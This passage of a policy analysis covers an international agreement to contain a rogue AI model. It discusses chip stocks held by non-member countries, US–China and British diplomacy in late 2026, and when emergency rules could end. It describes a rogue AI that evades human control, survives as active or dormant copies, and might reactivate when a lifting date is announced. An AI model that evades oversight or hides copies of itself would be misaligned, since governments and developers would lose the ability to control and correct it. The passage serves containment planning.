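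If the coalition held 99 per cent of a world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents, the other 300,000 could still carry out four training runs at once, each as large as the largest of 2025 and lasting about three months. If 9 per cent of those chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, their number would take about 16 years to fall to 65,000, the number needed for one such run. The 300,000 chips could also run 18,750 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips joins.

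MIRI also expects non-members to have trouble running existing high-end models at a competitive cost. That would matter to a company selling AI services, but much less to a government that wanted one copy of a banned model for cyberattacks, since the government wouldn't need to profit from it.

Researchers could also move to a non-member country, and companies could shift forbidden work there. The draft agreement's ban on research would therefore apply to members' citizens and companies wherever they worked. That might deter a researcher with a family and property at home, but it would be less likely to deter someone who did not plan to return.

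None of these measures would work well against the two leading members. Both would sit on the council that decides on enforcement, and neither is likely to vote for sanctions against itself. If one of them kept a banned model, the other would have to rely on its own trade restrictions, sabotage or withdrawal from the agreement. Some smaller countries might refuse to join because the strictest penalties would apply only to them.

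### Official positions in December 2026

American and Chinese officials are discussing AI risks, but they have not agreed to any restrictions. In September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, the two governments agreed to the alert system and to a regular dialogue, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

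In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares these steps to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary ways to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. She notes that they include no enforcement or verification. Even so, an alert channel is close to what the participants in RAND's exercise wanted. Its usefulness will depend on details that neither government had made public by mid-November, including who will staff it and what happens after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

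Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its risks. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

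Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026). Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency and to put international agreement ahead of a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

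Incident reporting and independent checks would help governments notice a rebuild, but they wouldn't limit who may own chips or run a particular model. The plan also faces American reservations and a tight timetable, according to Politico reporting cited in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Trump's opposition to global rules is probably the largest obstacle.

The strictest official proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next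 Congress. Even if the full bill became law, it would bind only people and companies within reach of American courts. Like the draft treaty, it might not cover a rogue AI that fell short of superintelligence.

An incident would at least give these talks a specific subject. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two countries consult after an incident and review it together, with technical officials and industry representatives taking part. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing methods for testing whether a model can evade human control. Such tests could help both countries check new systems for the flaw involved in the incident without exchanging models.

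### When the rules could end

Governments would accept strict rules more easily if they knew the conditions for lifting them. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. That could take a long time. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

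For a banned model, officials might prefer to end the rules once they are confident that no copy survives. Years without an outbreak would be some evidence of this, but only for copies that are trying to act. Suppose officials initially see an even chance that an active copy survived, and think such a copy would have a 30 per cent chance of revealing itself each year. The chance that it would stay unnoticed for ten years is 0.7^10, or 2.8 per cent. After ten quiet years, officials should put the chance that an active copy survives at 0.028/(1 + 0.028), or just under 3 per cent.

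The answer is very different if the copy may be dormant. If half of the initial risk comes from a file on a disconnected drive, seeing no activity tells officials nothing about that half. The chance that a copy survives is then still about 34 per cent after ten years, and it never falls below a third.

Smallpox is a useful comparison because governments ended costly measures against it while laboratories still held the virus. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. After two years of searching for further cases, an international commission certified that the disease was gone, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Countries then stopped routine vaccination because the disease no longer circulated and they could respond if it returned. The United States and Russia still keep official stocks of the virus, and in 2014 staff found forgotten vials in a storeroom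 near Washington.

A similar test for a rogue AI would be whether its return would still be catastrophic. Before lifting the most expensive restrictions, officials could require that investigators understand the original flaw, that developers have repaired the security weaknesses the AI exploited, and that every known data centre has passed a search. They could keep the ban on the model itself indefinitely, since a law against possessing one file burdens honest people very little. The test would fail if the AI's most dangerous ability was one that nobody can defend against, such as designing a pathogen.

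Who decides when to end the rules matters as much as the test for ending them. If the United States and China both had to agree to end the rules, either could prolong them to hold the other back. Requiring both to agree to continue them would protect better against permanent emergency powers, but either could then end the rules too early, which is riskier while copies of the AI may be active. Negotiators could use the first arrangement for a fixed period, perhaps two years, then switch to the second. An independent commission like the one for smallpox could publish its assessment before each vote, making it harder for a government to invent a threat or deny one.

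Expiry dates alone may not be enough. American law makes national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, first by a majority and later by at least 60 per cent. Because two governments can't form a 60 per cent majority between them, each could instead need growing support for every extension, either in its own legislature or from the agreement's other members. In China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature, only the other members' votes would be a real check.

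An announced end date could also be the signal that activates a dormant copy, as in Gruetzemacher's example. Governments could reduce this risk by lifting the rules for one region or type of data centre at a time and watching for signs of activity before going further. They would also need to keep trained inspectors and an up-to-date chip register for some time, so that they could restore the controls quickly. Keeping them makes it safer to end the emergency early, but it also preserves much of the enforcement system that critics fear would become permanent.
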